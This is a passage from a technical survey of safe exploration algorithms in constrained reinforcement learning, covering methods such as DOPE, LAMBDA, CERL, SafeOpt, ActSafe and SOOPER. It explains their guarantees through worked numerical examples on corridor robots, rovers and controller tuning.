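The mixture loses at most (1 − α)H and gains a bonus of αbx. Setting the two equal gives b = H/(d − d_b). Since x drops out, one fixed weight works however uncertain the agent is. If the baseline's cost is uncertain too, the baseline's own bonus makes up the difference and b stays the same. Multiplying b by the penalty's weight on W, which is H, gives DOPE's H²/(d − d_b). The 3 in front of w also comes from making the bonus large enough. The penalised cost may exceed the true cost by 2w, because the average may already be too high by w. The third w covers the error in the reward estimate.

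A weaker bonus can leave the agent permanently on a worse policy. Suppose the example has a third policy, which the agent knows thoroughly, with a reward of 8 and a cost of 5, while the baseline earns 0 and π* earns 10. If the bonus only matches the penalty (b = 1), π* has a raised reward of 14 and the half-and-half mixture scores 7, so the agent picks the familiar policy with its 8. Running that policy gives it no information about π*, so the agent never switches and loses 2 in every episode. With b = 2.5 the mixture scores 10, so the agent picks it and explores π*.

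The same mechanism would work for the corridor robot, which can enter B in 64% of episodes once it is allowed to randomize. If B's average cost stays at 0.3 and its starting half-width of 0.5 corresponds to four trips, B passes the test without mixing after about ten more episodes. If B's true cost is 0.7, the mixture's expected cost at the start is 0.52, still under the limit of 0.6.

Yet in that second case the robot spends nearly two thirds of its early episodes in a corridor that exceeds the budget on average, and the theorem still counts this as zero violation. Bura and colleagues warn that the system may enter harmful states for a small fraction of the time, which could be unacceptable in a power grid where doing so trips a breaker. If a designer requires every route to pass the test on its own, the mixing argument no longer applies, and π* can stay barred however large the bonus is.

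### What the bounds promise

From here the regret proof follows the same path as for OptCMDP, except that the larger bonus now counts as part of the planner's error. Bura and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − 5δ every policy DOPE runs is safe, and that its regret grows at most like

[H³S/(d − d_b)]·√(AK)

up to logarithms. This is H/(d − d_b) times the bound they give for OptCMDP, or 2.5 times in the streaming problem. A baseline with a cost of 4.9 would raise the factor to 100, because it leaves almost no room for mixing. (In their experiments, though, baselines closer to the budget did slightly better.)

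DOPE's bound is also smaller than OptPess-LP's by a factor of √S, but only in the term that grows with the number of episodes. The theorem omits the terms that don't grow, including S⁴H⁹A/(d − d_b)², which appears in the proof. The table applies both sets of formulas to the streaming problem. Its last three rows ignore logarithms and hidden constants.

| | OptPess-LP | DOPE |
|---|---|---|
| Model used for planning | Average | Any in the confidence set |
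| Unknowns in the linear program | 420 | 8,820 |
| Episodes spent on the baseline | 46 million | 550,000 |
| Regret, growing part | 34,000·√K | 7,400·√K |
| Regret, fixed part | 460 million | 24 trillion |

DOPE's bound is uninformative for the first 2.4 trillion episodes, because its fixed term alone is larger than the total loss of an agent that lost the maximum of 10 in every episode. The bound for OptPess-LP becomes informative after about 76 million episodes, and DOPE's becomes the smaller of the two only after something like 10¹⁸. These figures reflect loose proofs more than the behaviour of the algorithms. A later section compares how the algorithms performed. The useful part of the theorem in practice is its safety guarantee, which holds from the first episode.

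### When the agent knows no safe policy

Liu and colleagues also consider an agent that knows some policy has a cost of d_b but doesn't know which one. Zero violation isn't achievable in this setting, so they aim for a total violation that stops growing. Their second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, uses a Lagrange multiplier and is optimistic about cost as well as reward. Its pessimism comes from tightening the budget by a margin that shrinks roughly like 1/√k in episode k.

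In the early episodes the margin is larger than the whole budget, so no policy can satisfy the tightened constraint. The multiplier therefore keeps rising, which pushes the agent towards low-cost policies. The margins are chosen so that their sum eventually becomes large enough to cancel the errors of the optimistic estimates, which keeps the total excess below a constant however long the agent runs.

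The constant can be huge. In the streaming problem, the margin takes about 48 billion episodes to fall to half the distance between d_b and d, and the proof allows a violation in every episode until then. The total is also a net sum, so episodes below the cost limit can offset violations in others. FlexDOME, described earlier, avoids this with a margin that shrinks much more slowly.

### Taking the extremes of five sampled worlds

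All of this needs a table with a row for every state, so it can't help a robot with a camera. LAMBDA, the algorithm that As and colleagues propose, carries the same pairing over to a learned world model. Its agent sees images of 64 by 64 pixels. The world model compresses them into an internal state and predicts how that state will change. With P as the set of plausible models, the agent's problem is

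maximise over π: [max over p in P of R(π, p)] subject to [max over p′ in P of C(π, p′)] ≤ d

LAMBDA approximates this set with sampled models. It draws them using SWAG, which tracks how a network's weights move during training, fits a bell curve to them and samples new weights from the curve. In the paper's illustration, the agent samples five models and runs its policy for a short stretch in each, starting from a state in its stored data. For each model, it adds up the predicted rewards, including a critic network's estimate of later rewards, and does the same for costs with a second critic. It then keeps the highest reward total and the highest cost total. With the paper's settings, it generates about 12 million simulated steps for every real episode of 1,000 steps.

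To respect the budget, LAMBDA uses an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared term to the usual penalty. While the constraint is active, the agent maximises

R − λ(C − d) − (μ/2)(C − d)²

where μ is a penalty strength that never decreases during training. After each update, λ changes by μ(C − d), and it can't go below zero. Take a budget of 25 with λ = 0.1 and μ = 0.01. A worst-case cost of 30 subtracts 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625 from the objective and raises λ to 0.15. A worst-case cost of 10 would bring λ down to 0, and the penalty term goes flat, so the agent then pursues reward alone.

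The highest reward and the highest cost may come from different models. An agent might have a shortcut across a floor it has never touched. In some sampled models the floor is dry, and the shortcut earns 20 with a collision cost of 5. In the others it is wet, and the shortcut earns 8 with a collision cost of 30. LAMBDA gives the shortcut a reward of 20 and a cost of 30, a combination that occurs in none of the sampled models. Because the agent takes the maximum separately for each starting state, the highest reward may also come from one model at one spot and a different model a metre away.

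The reward and cost estimates don't need to come from the same model, because one measures how good the policy could be and the other checks whether any plausible model makes it unsafe. If the highest of the five costs is within the budget, the policy is within the budget in all five models, including the one that supplied the reward. Mixing models also has a limited effect on the penalised objective, which combines reward and cost in one number. If λ is the penalty per unit of cost, the shortcut scores 20 − 5λ in the dry world, 8 − 30λ in the wet world, and 20 − 30λ when the dry world's reward is combined with the wet world's cost. The mixed score always falls between the other two.

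However, the maximum over five samples is a much weaker safeguard than the worst case over a whole confidence set. Even if the sampling were perfect, so that the true world were like a sixth draw from the same distribution, the true world would have the highest cost of the six for a given policy with probability one in six. The agent would therefore underestimate the cost about 17% of the time, and it would need 99 samples to reduce this to 1%. The optimiser makes underestimation more likely, because it searches for policies that look safe in these particular samples. The paper assumes that the true model is among the plausible ones, but it doesn't claim safety during training. LAMBDA can start from a random policy, and the paper leaves open how to satisfy the constraint during learning.

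### Hope about ignorance, caution about chance

An agent can separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty instead of separating reward from cost. In *Mind the Uncertainty* (2023), Vlastelica and colleagues describe an agent that plans with an ensemble of networks, each of which predicts a range of outcomes. The agent is optimistic about epistemic uncertainty and pessimistic about aleatoric uncertainty.

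The ensemble can separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty because each network predicts both a mean and a variance. The average of the variances measures aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the means measures epistemic uncertainty, which is how much the networks disagree. Suppose two networks predict how far a robot will slide sideways. On a well-known icy patch, both predict a mean of 0 with a variance of 0.09. On a new floor, one predicts a slide of 0.3 to the left and the other 0.3 to the right, both with zero variance. The total variance is 0.09 in both places, but it is all aleatoric on the ice and all epistemic on the new floor. An agent that separates the two can avoid the ice and explore the new floor, while one that uses only the total treats both places alike.

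The split avoids the cancellation in the single score r + bσ − pσ because the bonus and the penalty now multiply different quantities. The split alone doesn't make the agent safe, though. The robot is uncertain about the cost of corridor B because it lacks data, so an agent that is optimistic about everything it hasn't yet learned will enter. Caution about chance doesn't prevent this, because it protects the agent only from risks whose odds it knows. Vlastelica and colleagues add separate constraints on the probability of harm, and in unfamiliar places the agent's safety depends on those constraints accounting for disagreement between networks. ORAC, from the previous section, makes the same split inside its cost estimate.

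### Staying away from the edge

In *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization*, As, Krause and Sukhija (2024) return to the question that LAMBDA left open. Their algorithm, CERL, keeps the cost half of LAMBDA's formula, so each policy has to meet the budget in the worst of several sampled models. CERL samples these models from an ensemble of networks instead of using SWAG. It drops the maximum over models for the reward, and so lacks that kind of optimism.

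The other change concerns how the agent stays within the budget while its policy is still changing. A Lagrange multiplier rises only after the estimated cost has passed the budget, so the policy may spend a while on the wrong side. CERL uses a log barrier, which acts before the policy gets there. With C_worst as the highest cost among the sampled models, the agent maximises

R + η·log(d − C_worst)

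where η sets the strength of the barrier. (The paper prints the second term with a minus sign, which is the convention for minimising.) As the worst-case cost approaches the budget, the logarithm falls without limit. With η = 1, the push away from the budget is 0.1 for each unit of cost when 10 units of budget remain, 1 when one unit remains, and 100 when a hundredth remains. The optimiser also shortens its steps near the edge so that it doesn't jump over the barrier in a single update.

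Since the logarithm of a negative number is undefined, the method has to start from a policy that is already safe. The underlying optimiser guarantees that no intermediate policy breaks the constraint, but only if the dynamics are smooth, the first policy is safe and the gradient estimates are unbiased. According to the CERL paper, these conditions are hard to meet realistically and a theoretical guarantee for CERL is practically impossible, so it offers experiments instead, which a later section covers. The paper also notes that many real applications need safety in every state, not just on average.

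The CERL paper divides safe exploration into three jobs: estimating a pessimistic set of safe policies, improving the policy inside that set, and expanding the set. CERL does the first two, and the paper notes that the third generally needs some form of pure exploration. Without pure exploration, a corridor robot that judges reward by its averages takes A in every episode, even when it could try B within the budget by tossing a coin to choose between them.

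## Widen the region known to be safe, step by step

An agent can explore and exploit well inside the region it knows to be safe and still never find the best policy, because that policy may lie outside. To reach it, the agent also needs expansion, which means gathering data inside the safe region to show that more policies are safe. Ordinary optimistic exploration does this badly because it seeks uncertain places where the reward might be high, while the data needed to show that a new policy is safe may come from a place where the reward is certain to be low.

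The entrance to corridor B is such a place, so optimism about reward never sends the robot there. To expand the safe region, the robot temporarily ignores reward and picks the option with the least certain cost among those that pass the budget test. That option is the entrance, whose cost interval has a half-width of 0.2, compared with 0.05 for A.

Suppose, generously, that each visit to the entrance teaches the robot as much about B's cost as a full trip would. B's starting half-width of 0.5 corresponded to four trips, so twelve visits bring the total to sixteen and halve the half-width to 0.25. If the average cost stays at 0.3, B's upper bound falls from 0.8 to 0.55. That is below 0.6, so the robot may now enter B.

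Each visit earns about 0.7 less than a trip through A, so the robot loses 8.4 in reward over the whole detour. If B's true reward is 1.2, the robot earns that back in 42 trips. If B's true cost is 0.7, the average drifts upwards, B stays closed, and the robot has lost 8.4 without exceeding the budget. The optimistic robot exceeded the budget on 96 trips in the same corridor.

DOPE needs no separate expansion step because it is allowed to mix policies, which lets it enter B part of the time. Expansion matters most where mixing isn't allowed, for example because a single visit to a harmful state counts as a violation.

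### Going only where the way back is likely

Most exploration algorithms assume ergodicity, which means that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. This assumption fails for a helicopter that can crash or a skier who can enter a valley without a lift. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel therefore have the agent maximise reward plus the usual exploration bonus, but only over δ-safe policies. A policy is δ-safe if the agent, whenever it is recalled, can return to its starting state with probability at least δ.

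A single return policy has to work in every world the agent believes possible. Suppose the way home is through the left door in one plausible world and through the right door in another. A way home exists in both, but an agent that can't tell the two worlds apart may still fail to get back.

Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely. Moldovan and Abbeel instead constrain a lower bound on the probability of return, which they compute by planning in the average model and subtracting a penalty for uncertainty. One of their grid maps shows why the penalty is necessary. The agent can step down to a square in the east, and the way back is open for four of the five possible heights of a square it hasn't seen, so the true probability of return is 0.8. The way is either open or blocked, so trying again doesn't help. But in the average model each attempt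 to climb back succeeds 80% of the time, so an agent that keeps trying is certain to return.

For a move that works with probability p, the penalty is 2p(1 − p) per attempt, or 0.32 here. The agent needs 1.25 attempts on average in the average model, so the penalties add up to 0.4 and the lower bound is 0.6. The bound errs on the safe side, because it implies a 0.4 risk of being stranded, twice the true risk of 0.2.

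They also simulated a rover on a map of Mars covering two square kilometres. The rover could descend steep slopes but climb only gentle ones, so every crater was a trap. They measured how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain fell over 15,000 steps:

| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

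The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, so even the strictest rover in the table learned more than twice as much. A rover that applied the 0.98 requirement to the average model, without the charge, did as badly as the unconstrained one. These results cover one map, but wherever mistakes are final, an agent that avoids them has more time to explore.

### Letting one measurement certify its neighbours

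The δ-safe explorer stays where it can get home, but its objective doesn't reward it for expanding the region known to be safe. SafeOpt, introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015), makes that an explicit goal. Its agent picks settings rather than moving between states. It picks a setting x, such as a pattern of currents on an electrode array in a patient's spine, and observes a noisy value of an unknown function f(x), such as the response of the patient's muscles. It looks for the highest f, but it must never pick a setting where f(x) is below a threshold h.

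If f could jump anywhere, a measurement would carry no information about untried settings. The method therefore assumes that f changes by at most L per unit of distance, a property called Lipschitz continuity. A Gaussian process gives each setting an interval with a lower end l(x) and an upper end u(x). A new setting x′ joins the safe set if some setting x already in it satisfies

l(x) − L·dist(x, x′) ≥ h

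Whether anyone can know L in practice is a matter for a later section.

Suppose the setting is a dial, the safety threshold h is 0.5, and the response changes by at most 0.1 per notch. At notch 5 the response is 0.80 ± 0.05, so it is at least 0.75. Two notches away it is at least 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.55, so every setting within two notches is certified safe. Three notches away the guarantee drops to 0.45, which is below h. The agent can then try notch 3 and, with enough data there, certify notch 2.

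SafeOpt considers two overlapping groups of safe settings. Maximisers could still be the best setting, because their u(x) is at least as high as the highest lower end in the safe set. Expanders could add a new setting to the safe set if they measured as high as u(x), which means that u(x) − L·dist(x, x′) ≥ h for some x′ outside the set. In each round, SafeOpt tries the setting with the widest interval in either group.

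Suppose notch 2 has a response of 0.64 ± 0.06 and notch 1 is still outside the safe set. Notch 2 can't be the best, since its upper end of 0.70 is below 0.75. But it is an expander, because 0.70 − 0.1 = 0.60 passes the test for notch 1. Its interval is also wider than the one at notch 5, so SafeOpt tries notch 2 first. With 2.25 times as much data, the half-width falls to 0.04, the lower end rises to 0.60, and notch 1 becomes safe. An agent that always picks the highest upper end chooses notch 5, at 0.85, and never learns whether notch 1 is safe.

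Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting and ends up within ε of the best value it could safely reach. The number of tries it needs grows with the size of the reachable region and with 1/ε². The proof uses the fact that once the intervals of all expanders are narrower than ε, either the safe set grows or nothing is left to add to it.

SafeOpt's guarantee covers only the settings it can safely reach. If an excellent setting lies beyond a stretch of harmful ones, SafeOpt will never try it, and neither will any other algorithm that relies on the same assumptions and tries only settings it can certify as safe.

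Sui and colleagues tested whether expanding the safe region helps by comparing SafeOpt with a variant that always picks the certified setting whose confidence interval has the highest upper end. On 100 random functions, each with 100 different starting points, SafeOpt came closer to the best reachable value, because the variant sometimes got stuck behind low-value settings at the edge of the safe region. The gap was small on real data. When the two algorithms recommended films from a set of recorded ratings, SafeOpt reached a slightly larger share of the films. On data from 351 spinal stimulations in injured rats, they chose settings with nearly the same average response. An ordinary optimistic algorithm soon broke the safety limit in both of these tests.

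### Drones, room heating and racing cars

Engineers soon used the method on hardware, where each setting is a choice of controller parameters and each measurement is a short run of the machine. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) describes tuning the controller of a four-rotor drone. The tuning starts from one choice of parameters known to be safe, and the safe set grows over 13 evaluations.

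This version does not use L. A setting counts as safe if its own confidence interval, computed with a multiplier of 2, lies above the threshold. To test whether a safe setting is an expander, the algorithm updates the Gaussian process with a hypothetical measurement there, equal to the most favourable plausible value. The setting is an expander if this update would certify at least one new setting as safe. *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023) uses the same approach with several constraints, and a setting counts as safe only if it meets all of them in the worst case.

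*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) cites further applications of safe sets to deep brain stimulation, walking robots, an autonomous racing car near its handling limit, room temperature control and quadcopters. It describes the methods as remarkably data-efficient on real systems and safe during learning. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) extends the idea to systems that change over time, where earlier measurements may no longer hold. Its test for expanding the safe set subtracts a second margin to account for this change.

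All these successes involve simple controllers with few parameters. SafeOpt has to keep track of every candidate setting, and the number of settings grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With 50 values per parameter, two parameters give 2,500 combinations and six give about 16 billion. One variant described in *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021) avoids tracking every setting by building the maximisers and expanders from swarms of moving candidate points. Even so, according to As, Sukhija and colleagues, such methods are hard to scale beyond a few parameters, which rules out neural network policies.

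### Places the agent has to walk to

SafeOpt can jump from any setting to any other, but a rover has to drive, so a safe spot is useless to it if the only road there is unsafe or if it can't get out again. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) presents SafeMDP, an algorithm that adds two conditions to the smoothness test. The rover must be able to reach the new state in one step from the current safe set, and to return to that set through states that pass the smoothness test. A flat ledge that the rover can drop onto but not climb off fails the second condition.

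In each round SafeMDP picks the expander with the widest interval, and the rover drives there by the shortest safe path and takes a measurement. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the rover never enters an unsafe state and eventually classifies everything it could safely reach, up to accuracy ε. They describe this as the first result on full exploration under a safety constraint in a Markov decision process.

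The result depends on the strong assumption that the rover knows exactly where each action leads and only the safety of the places is unknown. Moldovan and Abbeel had warned that, in general, one can't define safety by listing safe states. In their example, a state lies on the route of a policy that is safe at the 0.8 level and also on the route of one that is certain to end in a trap, so whether the agent may go there depends on what it does next and how often. A list of states is enough when movement is known and deterministic and the limit applies to each state separately, which is why SafeMDP needs much less computation.

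SafeMDP ignores reward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Wachi and Sui add a second step, in which the safe region is fixed and the agent can be optimistic about reward inside it without considering safety further. Their method follows *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018), which split SafeOpt into an expansion stage of fixed length and an optimisation stage. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) also explores first, but it picks settings at random instead of looking for expanders.

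But full expansion wastes time, since the agent keeps measuring the edges of regions where there is nothing to gain. Wachi and Sui therefore track two sets. The pessimistic safe set contains the states that are safe even at the lower end of the interval and that the agent can reach and return from. The optimistic safe set contains every state that might still be safe. The agent plans as if it could enter the whole optimistic set, using the upper end of the reward interval for states outside the pessimistic set and the lower end for states inside it. If the best plan stays inside the pessimistic set, expanding further can't increase the agent's reward, so it stops.

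In the corridor example, B's best-case reward is 1.4 and A's worst-case reward is 0.9, so the robot keeps expanding the safe region. If B could earn at most 0.85, the robot would stop, however uncertain B's cost was. A more practical version of the test multiplies the best-case reward of each state outside the safe region by the probability that the state is safe. If B's cost follows a bell curve with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.5, the probability that it is below 0.6 is about 0.73. The weighted reward is about 1.02, which is still above 0.9, so the robot continues.

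Wachi and Sui tested this on a simulated rover on a Mars map of 40 by 30 squares, where slopes above 25 degrees were unsafe and the reward was a random smooth function. The table gives reward as a share of what an agent with full knowledge earned.

| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| Expand first, stop early (practical test) | 0.81 |
| Expand first, stop early (strict test) | 0.78 |
| Pursue reward while expanding (an earlier algorithm) | 0.59 |
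| Expand fully, then pursue reward | 0.49 |
| Expand only (SafeMDP) | 0.34 |

No method took an unsafe action. Expanding the safe region fully before pursuing reward did worse than the earlier algorithm that mixes the two, so separating the stages helped only with early stopping. The proofs cover the strict test but not the practical one. Stopping early also weakens the theorem's guarantee, because one term in the bound on the gap to the best policy shrinks with the inverse square root of the stopping time. Stopping after a quarter of the steps roughly doubles that term.

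### From safe places to safe policies

ActSafe, an algorithm by As, Sukhija and colleagues, drops the assumption that the agent knows where its actions lead. States and actions are continuous. The agent knows the reward and cost functions, but all it knows about the dynamics is that they are smooth. As usual, the expected total cost per episode must be at most d. The safe set now contains policies instead of places, and the agent starts with at least one policy that it knows to be safe.

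After each episode the agent updates its confidence set of models and computes the worst-case cost of a policy, P(π), which is the highest expected cost in any model in the set. A new policy π joins the safe set if some policy π′ already in it satisfies

P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d

This is SafeOpt's rule with policies in place of settings. P(π′) is the pessimistic value of something known, and D(π, π′) is the most that the cost can rise when the agent switches from π′ to π. At each state that π′ visits, let Δ be the distance between the actions of the two policies. Then D is the expected sum, over the H steps of an episode, of

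min(L_c·Δ, 2c_max) + H·c_max·min(L_f·Δ/ω, 1)

Here c_max is the highest cost per step, L_c and L_f bound how sharply the cost and the next state can change with the action, and ω is the amount of random noise in the dynamics. The first term covers the immediate difference in cost. The second covers the change in the next state, which can affect the rest of the episode. The second term is small when the shift in the next state is small compared with the noise, because the agent then mostly lands where it might have landed anyway.

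D grows quickly with the number of steps. With 10 steps, c_max = L_c = L_f = 1 and ω = 0.1, two policies that differ by Δ at every step give D = 10·(Δ + 100Δ) = 1,010Δ. If the budget is 5 and the worst-case cost is 3, the agent may change its actions by at most 0.002. With 100 steps and the same slack, that limit is about a hundred times smaller. Less noise also makes the rule stricter, and without any noise even the smallest change in action counts as the maximum possible shift.

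In the first phase the agent ignores reward. In each episode it runs the safe policy that promises the most model uncertainty along its path:

maximise E[Σ σ(s, a)] over all π in the safe set and all plausible models f

The agent is pessimistic about which policies it may run and optimistic about how much it will learn from them. It needs to be optimistic about the dynamics f because it has to predict which states it will pass through without yet knowing f. After a fixed number of episodes, it moves to the second phase and picks a safe policy based on its reward.

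ActSafe reduces uncertainty across the whole safe set without testing for expanders, so it also explores places where learning more could never add a new policy to the set. It has no equivalent of early stopping. This approach is simpler than SafeOpt's and avoids listing every candidate, but it can use episodes to learn dynamics that affect neither cost nor reward.

### What the theorem guarantees

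The first half of the theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy ActSafe runs is safe. If the true model is in the confidence set, P(π′) is at least the true cost of π′, and P(π′) + D(π, π′) is at least the true cost of π. The rule keeps this sum at most d, so the true cost of π is also at most d. The starting policies are safe by assumption, and the safety of each later policy follows from comparing it with an earlier one.

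After enough episodes, ActSafe also finds a policy whose reward is within ε of that of the best policy an agent could admit in m rounds of expansion if it knew every cost to within ε. It does this by exploring where the model is uncertain, which shrinks σ for every policy in the safe set. The costs predicted by the plausible models then converge, and the worst-case cost of each policy falls to within ε of its true cost. This lets policies just outside the set pass the safety test, and the agent repeats the process for m rounds.

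For its final choice, the theorem has the agent maximise worst-case reward, as an agent with a fixed dataset would.

The required number of episodes n satisfies

n/(γβ⁴) ≥ constant · (m + 1)·H⁶/ε²

where β is the confidence multiplier and γ measures how much the agent can learn from n episodes. Both may grow with n, and if γβ⁴ grew as fast as n, no number of episodes would be enough. Halving ε takes at least four times as many episodes and doubling the length of an episode at least 64 times as many. For episodes of only 10 steps, H⁶ is already a million. As, Sukhija and colleagues present the theorem as the first to give both safety and a finite number of episodes for this kind of learner in continuous spaces. For anyone who wants to run the algorithm, its value lies in the safety half and in the reason expansion works.

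### The version that runs

The exact algorithm is hard to implement because it would have to keep a list of safe policies in a continuous space. The practical version drops D and the list, and admits any policy whose own worst-case cost is at most d, which is the test that admitted corridor B. As, Sukhija and colleagues call the resulting set a conservative version of the original. By their definitions it can also be larger, because a policy far from every known safe one passes if its cost is at most d under every plausible model. Either way, every policy in the set is safe if the true model is in the confidence set.

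With this test, the agent solves one constrained problem per episode, using the same log barrier as CERL. In the first phase, it maximizes disagreement between models. This expands the region known to be safe, which CERL did not do. In the second phase, it maximizes the reward predicted by the most favourable model.

For tasks with camera images, the confidence set is an ensemble of world models, and the agent enforces pessimism with an uncertainty penalty like the one MOPO applies to reward. The theorem doesn't cover this version because a small ensemble may not contain the true dynamics. A later section describes the experimental results.

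The networks also start with random weights, so the agent has no safe policy to expand from. In the image experiments, it therefore collects data for 200,000 steps before it has to stay within the budget, and its violations during those steps don't count.

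## Explore from a trusted fallback policy

A trusted policy can give ActSafe its first safe set, and an agent can also keep one ready as a fallback throughout every episode. The agent can then try new behaviour, including dangerous behaviour, in its world model. In the real world, it acts on its own only while it could still hand control to the trusted policy and finish within the budget.

A trusted fallback makes the safety test easier to pass. DOPE and ActSafe have to show that an entire new policy stays within the safety budget over a whole episode. An agent with a fallback only has to check that its next action, followed by the fallback, stays within the budget. If its model is accurate for the first half of a new route but poor for the second, it can follow the first half and then switch to the fallback. This approach requires a fallback that can return the agent to safety from any state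 it reaches while exploring.

### When the agent hands over

SOOPER, the algorithm that Wendl and colleagues propose, keeps a running total of the cost so far in the episode. Before each step its exploring policy suggests an action a, and the agent computes

cost so far + γᵗ · Q(s,a)

Q(s,a) is a pessimistic estimate of the total cost of taking a in the current state s and then following the fallback. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later steps t count for less. If the sum is below the budget d, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the fallback takes over.

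Ideally Q would be the highest cost under any model in the confidence set, but searching the whole set is too expensive. SOOPER instead follows the fallback through the average model and charges c + λσ at each step, where c is the cost and σ the model's epistemic uncertainty. Wendl and colleagues prove that this charge is at least as high as the worst case if

λ = C · [γ/(1 − γ)] · (1 + √m) · β/ω

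Here m is the number of state variables, β the confidence multiplier, ω the size of the random noise, and C an upper bound on the cost per step. With γ = 0.99, m = 4, β = 2, ω = 0.1 and C = 1, λ comes to 5,940. An uncertainty of 0.001 would then add almost 6 to the estimated cost of a step whose true cost is at most 1. The implementation treats λ as an adjustable setting, so the theorem covers a run only if λ is set that high.

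The safety proof works step by step, because each action that passes the test leaves enough budget to hand over to the fallback on the next step. Suppose the budget is 5, the agent has incurred a cost of 2, and the proposed action would cost 0.5 and leave the fallback with a pessimistic cost of 1.5, ignoring the discount. The sum is 4, so the agent takes the action. The next proposal would cost 1 and leave the fallback with a pessimistic cost of 2, which brings the sum to 5.5, so the agent hands over instead. From this state the fallback costs at most 1.5 on average, so the total is at most 4 on average. If the first action of the episode fails the test, the agent follows the fallback from the start, which is safe by assumption. The proof also assumes that the fallback stays in control until the end of the episode once it takes over.

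This argument can fail when outcomes are random. Suppose the first action leads with equal probability to a bad state, where the fallback would cost 8, or a good state, where it would cost nothing. The average is 4, so the action passes the test. In the bad state the fallback takes over and the episode costs 8. In the good state the agent has incurred no cost yet, so the test lets it accumulate almost 5. The average over both is nearly 6.5, which is over the budget. The published proof seems not to cover this case, because it averages the fallback's cost over every state the agent might reach, not only those where the fallback takes over. The problem disappears when the next state is nearly certain, and it grows as the fallback's cost depends more on chance.

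### Training in a model that stops at the handover

SOOPER trains its exploring policy in the world model, where mistakes do no harm. Each simulated run ends when the handover test fails, and the simulation then adds a pessimistic estimate of the reward the fallback would earn from that state.

Suppose the fallback would earn at least 5 from a certain spot. A reckless route earns 2 on the way there and then fails the test, so its score is 2 + 5 = 7. A better route stays within the budget to the end and earns 9, so the agent learns to take it. If the simulation let the reckless route continue, that route might earn 12, and the agent would keep pursuing a reward it can never collect in reality because the fallback always takes over first.

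The estimate for the fallback is pessimistic, so a policy's score under the true dynamics is never higher than the reward the agent actually receives by running that policy with the handover rule. The objective also contains no cost term, so SOOPER needs no Lagrange multiplier and can train the policy with any standard method for unconstrained reinforcement learning.

### One bonus for exploring and expanding

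The agent still has to be drawn to places it knows badly. SOOPER plans in the average model and adds a bonus to every simulated step:

reward + (λ_explore + λ_expand) · σ

The first weight makes the agent optimistic about reward, and the second makes it gather data that reduce handovers. Since both multiply the same σ, they act as a single weight b. The safety penalty is separate and applies in the handover test.

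The safe set grows because data lower the fallback's pessimistic cost. If the fallback's true cost from some state is 1 but its pessimistic cost there is 4, an agent with a budget of 5 must switch to the fallback by the time it has incurred a cost of 1. Once more data bring the pessimistic cost down to 1.5, the agent can incur up to 3.5 before switching.

In the corridors, the entrance option is a trip into B that ends with a handover. If σ is the cost half-width, the robot takes this trip once b exceeds about 4.7, as before. This threshold is the reward the robot gives up divided by the extra uncertainty, or 0.7/0.15.

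A weight barely above that threshold produces little exploration. If half-widths shrink like 1/√n, the entrance's 0.2 corresponds to 25 trips and A's 0.05 to 400. With b = 4.7, the robot visits the entrance once, which lowers the bonus there slightly, and then takes A about 50 times before A's bonus has shrunk enough to make the entrance attractive again. With b = 5.6, it visits the entrance eight times in a row. If it again learns as much about B from each visit as from a full trip, and B's average cost stays at 0.3, B's worst-case cost falls to 0.59, which is low enough to allow the corridor. The robot gives up 5.6 in reward on this detour, which ends by itself because the bonus shrinks.

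ActSafe would explore for a fixed number of episodes regardless of the reward. SOOPER makes the detour only if the bonus exceeds the reward it gives up, so if the designer sets b too low, B may never open.

The regret proof requires much larger weights. The best policy may choose an action that the handover rule blocks, so the agent can't learn about that action by taking it. But the fallback then takes over, and if it acts partly at random, it will occasionally choose something close to the blocked action. The proof therefore requires a fallback that draws its actions from a bell curve, and the weight includes a factor for how much more often the best policy might choose an action than the fallback does. For two controls that each run from −1 to 1, such as steering and throttle, and a fallback with a standard deviation of 0.3, this factor is at least 3 × 10¹⁸. A standard deviation of 1 reduces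 it to about 86, but few people would trust a fallback that random.

### What the theorems promise

With probability at least 1 − δ, according to Wendl and colleagues, every episode meets the budget and the total reward regret over N episodes grows at most like

Γ^(7/2) · √N

where Γ measures how much the agent can learn about the dynamics from roughly N·log N observations. The average loss per episode goes to zero only if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7). For very smooth dynamics Γ grows like a power of log N, which is slow enough. For rougher dynamics the bound may be empty.

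This theorem limits the reward the agent loses while it is still learning, whereas ActSafe's theorem concerns only the policy the agent ends up with. The proof splits the loss into a part that comes from planning with an imperfect model, as in any optimistic method, and a part that comes from unnecessary handovers. If the agent knew the dynamics, the best policy would never need a handover. A pessimistic agent may still interrupt that policy, but only when its estimate overstates the cost by more than the margin the policy leaves. If the smallest margin is 0.5 and the average overstatement is 0.1, the chance of an unnecessary handover at a given step is at most 20%. Both parts of the loss shrink as σ shrinks.

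The theorems assume Gaussian noise, dynamics of limited and known complexity, known limits on how sharply the dynamics, reward and cost can change, and a confidence set that contains the true dynamics. The fallback must meet the budget under every model plausible at the start, and its cost from every state must be no higher than the best policy's. The best policy must also stay strictly below the budget.

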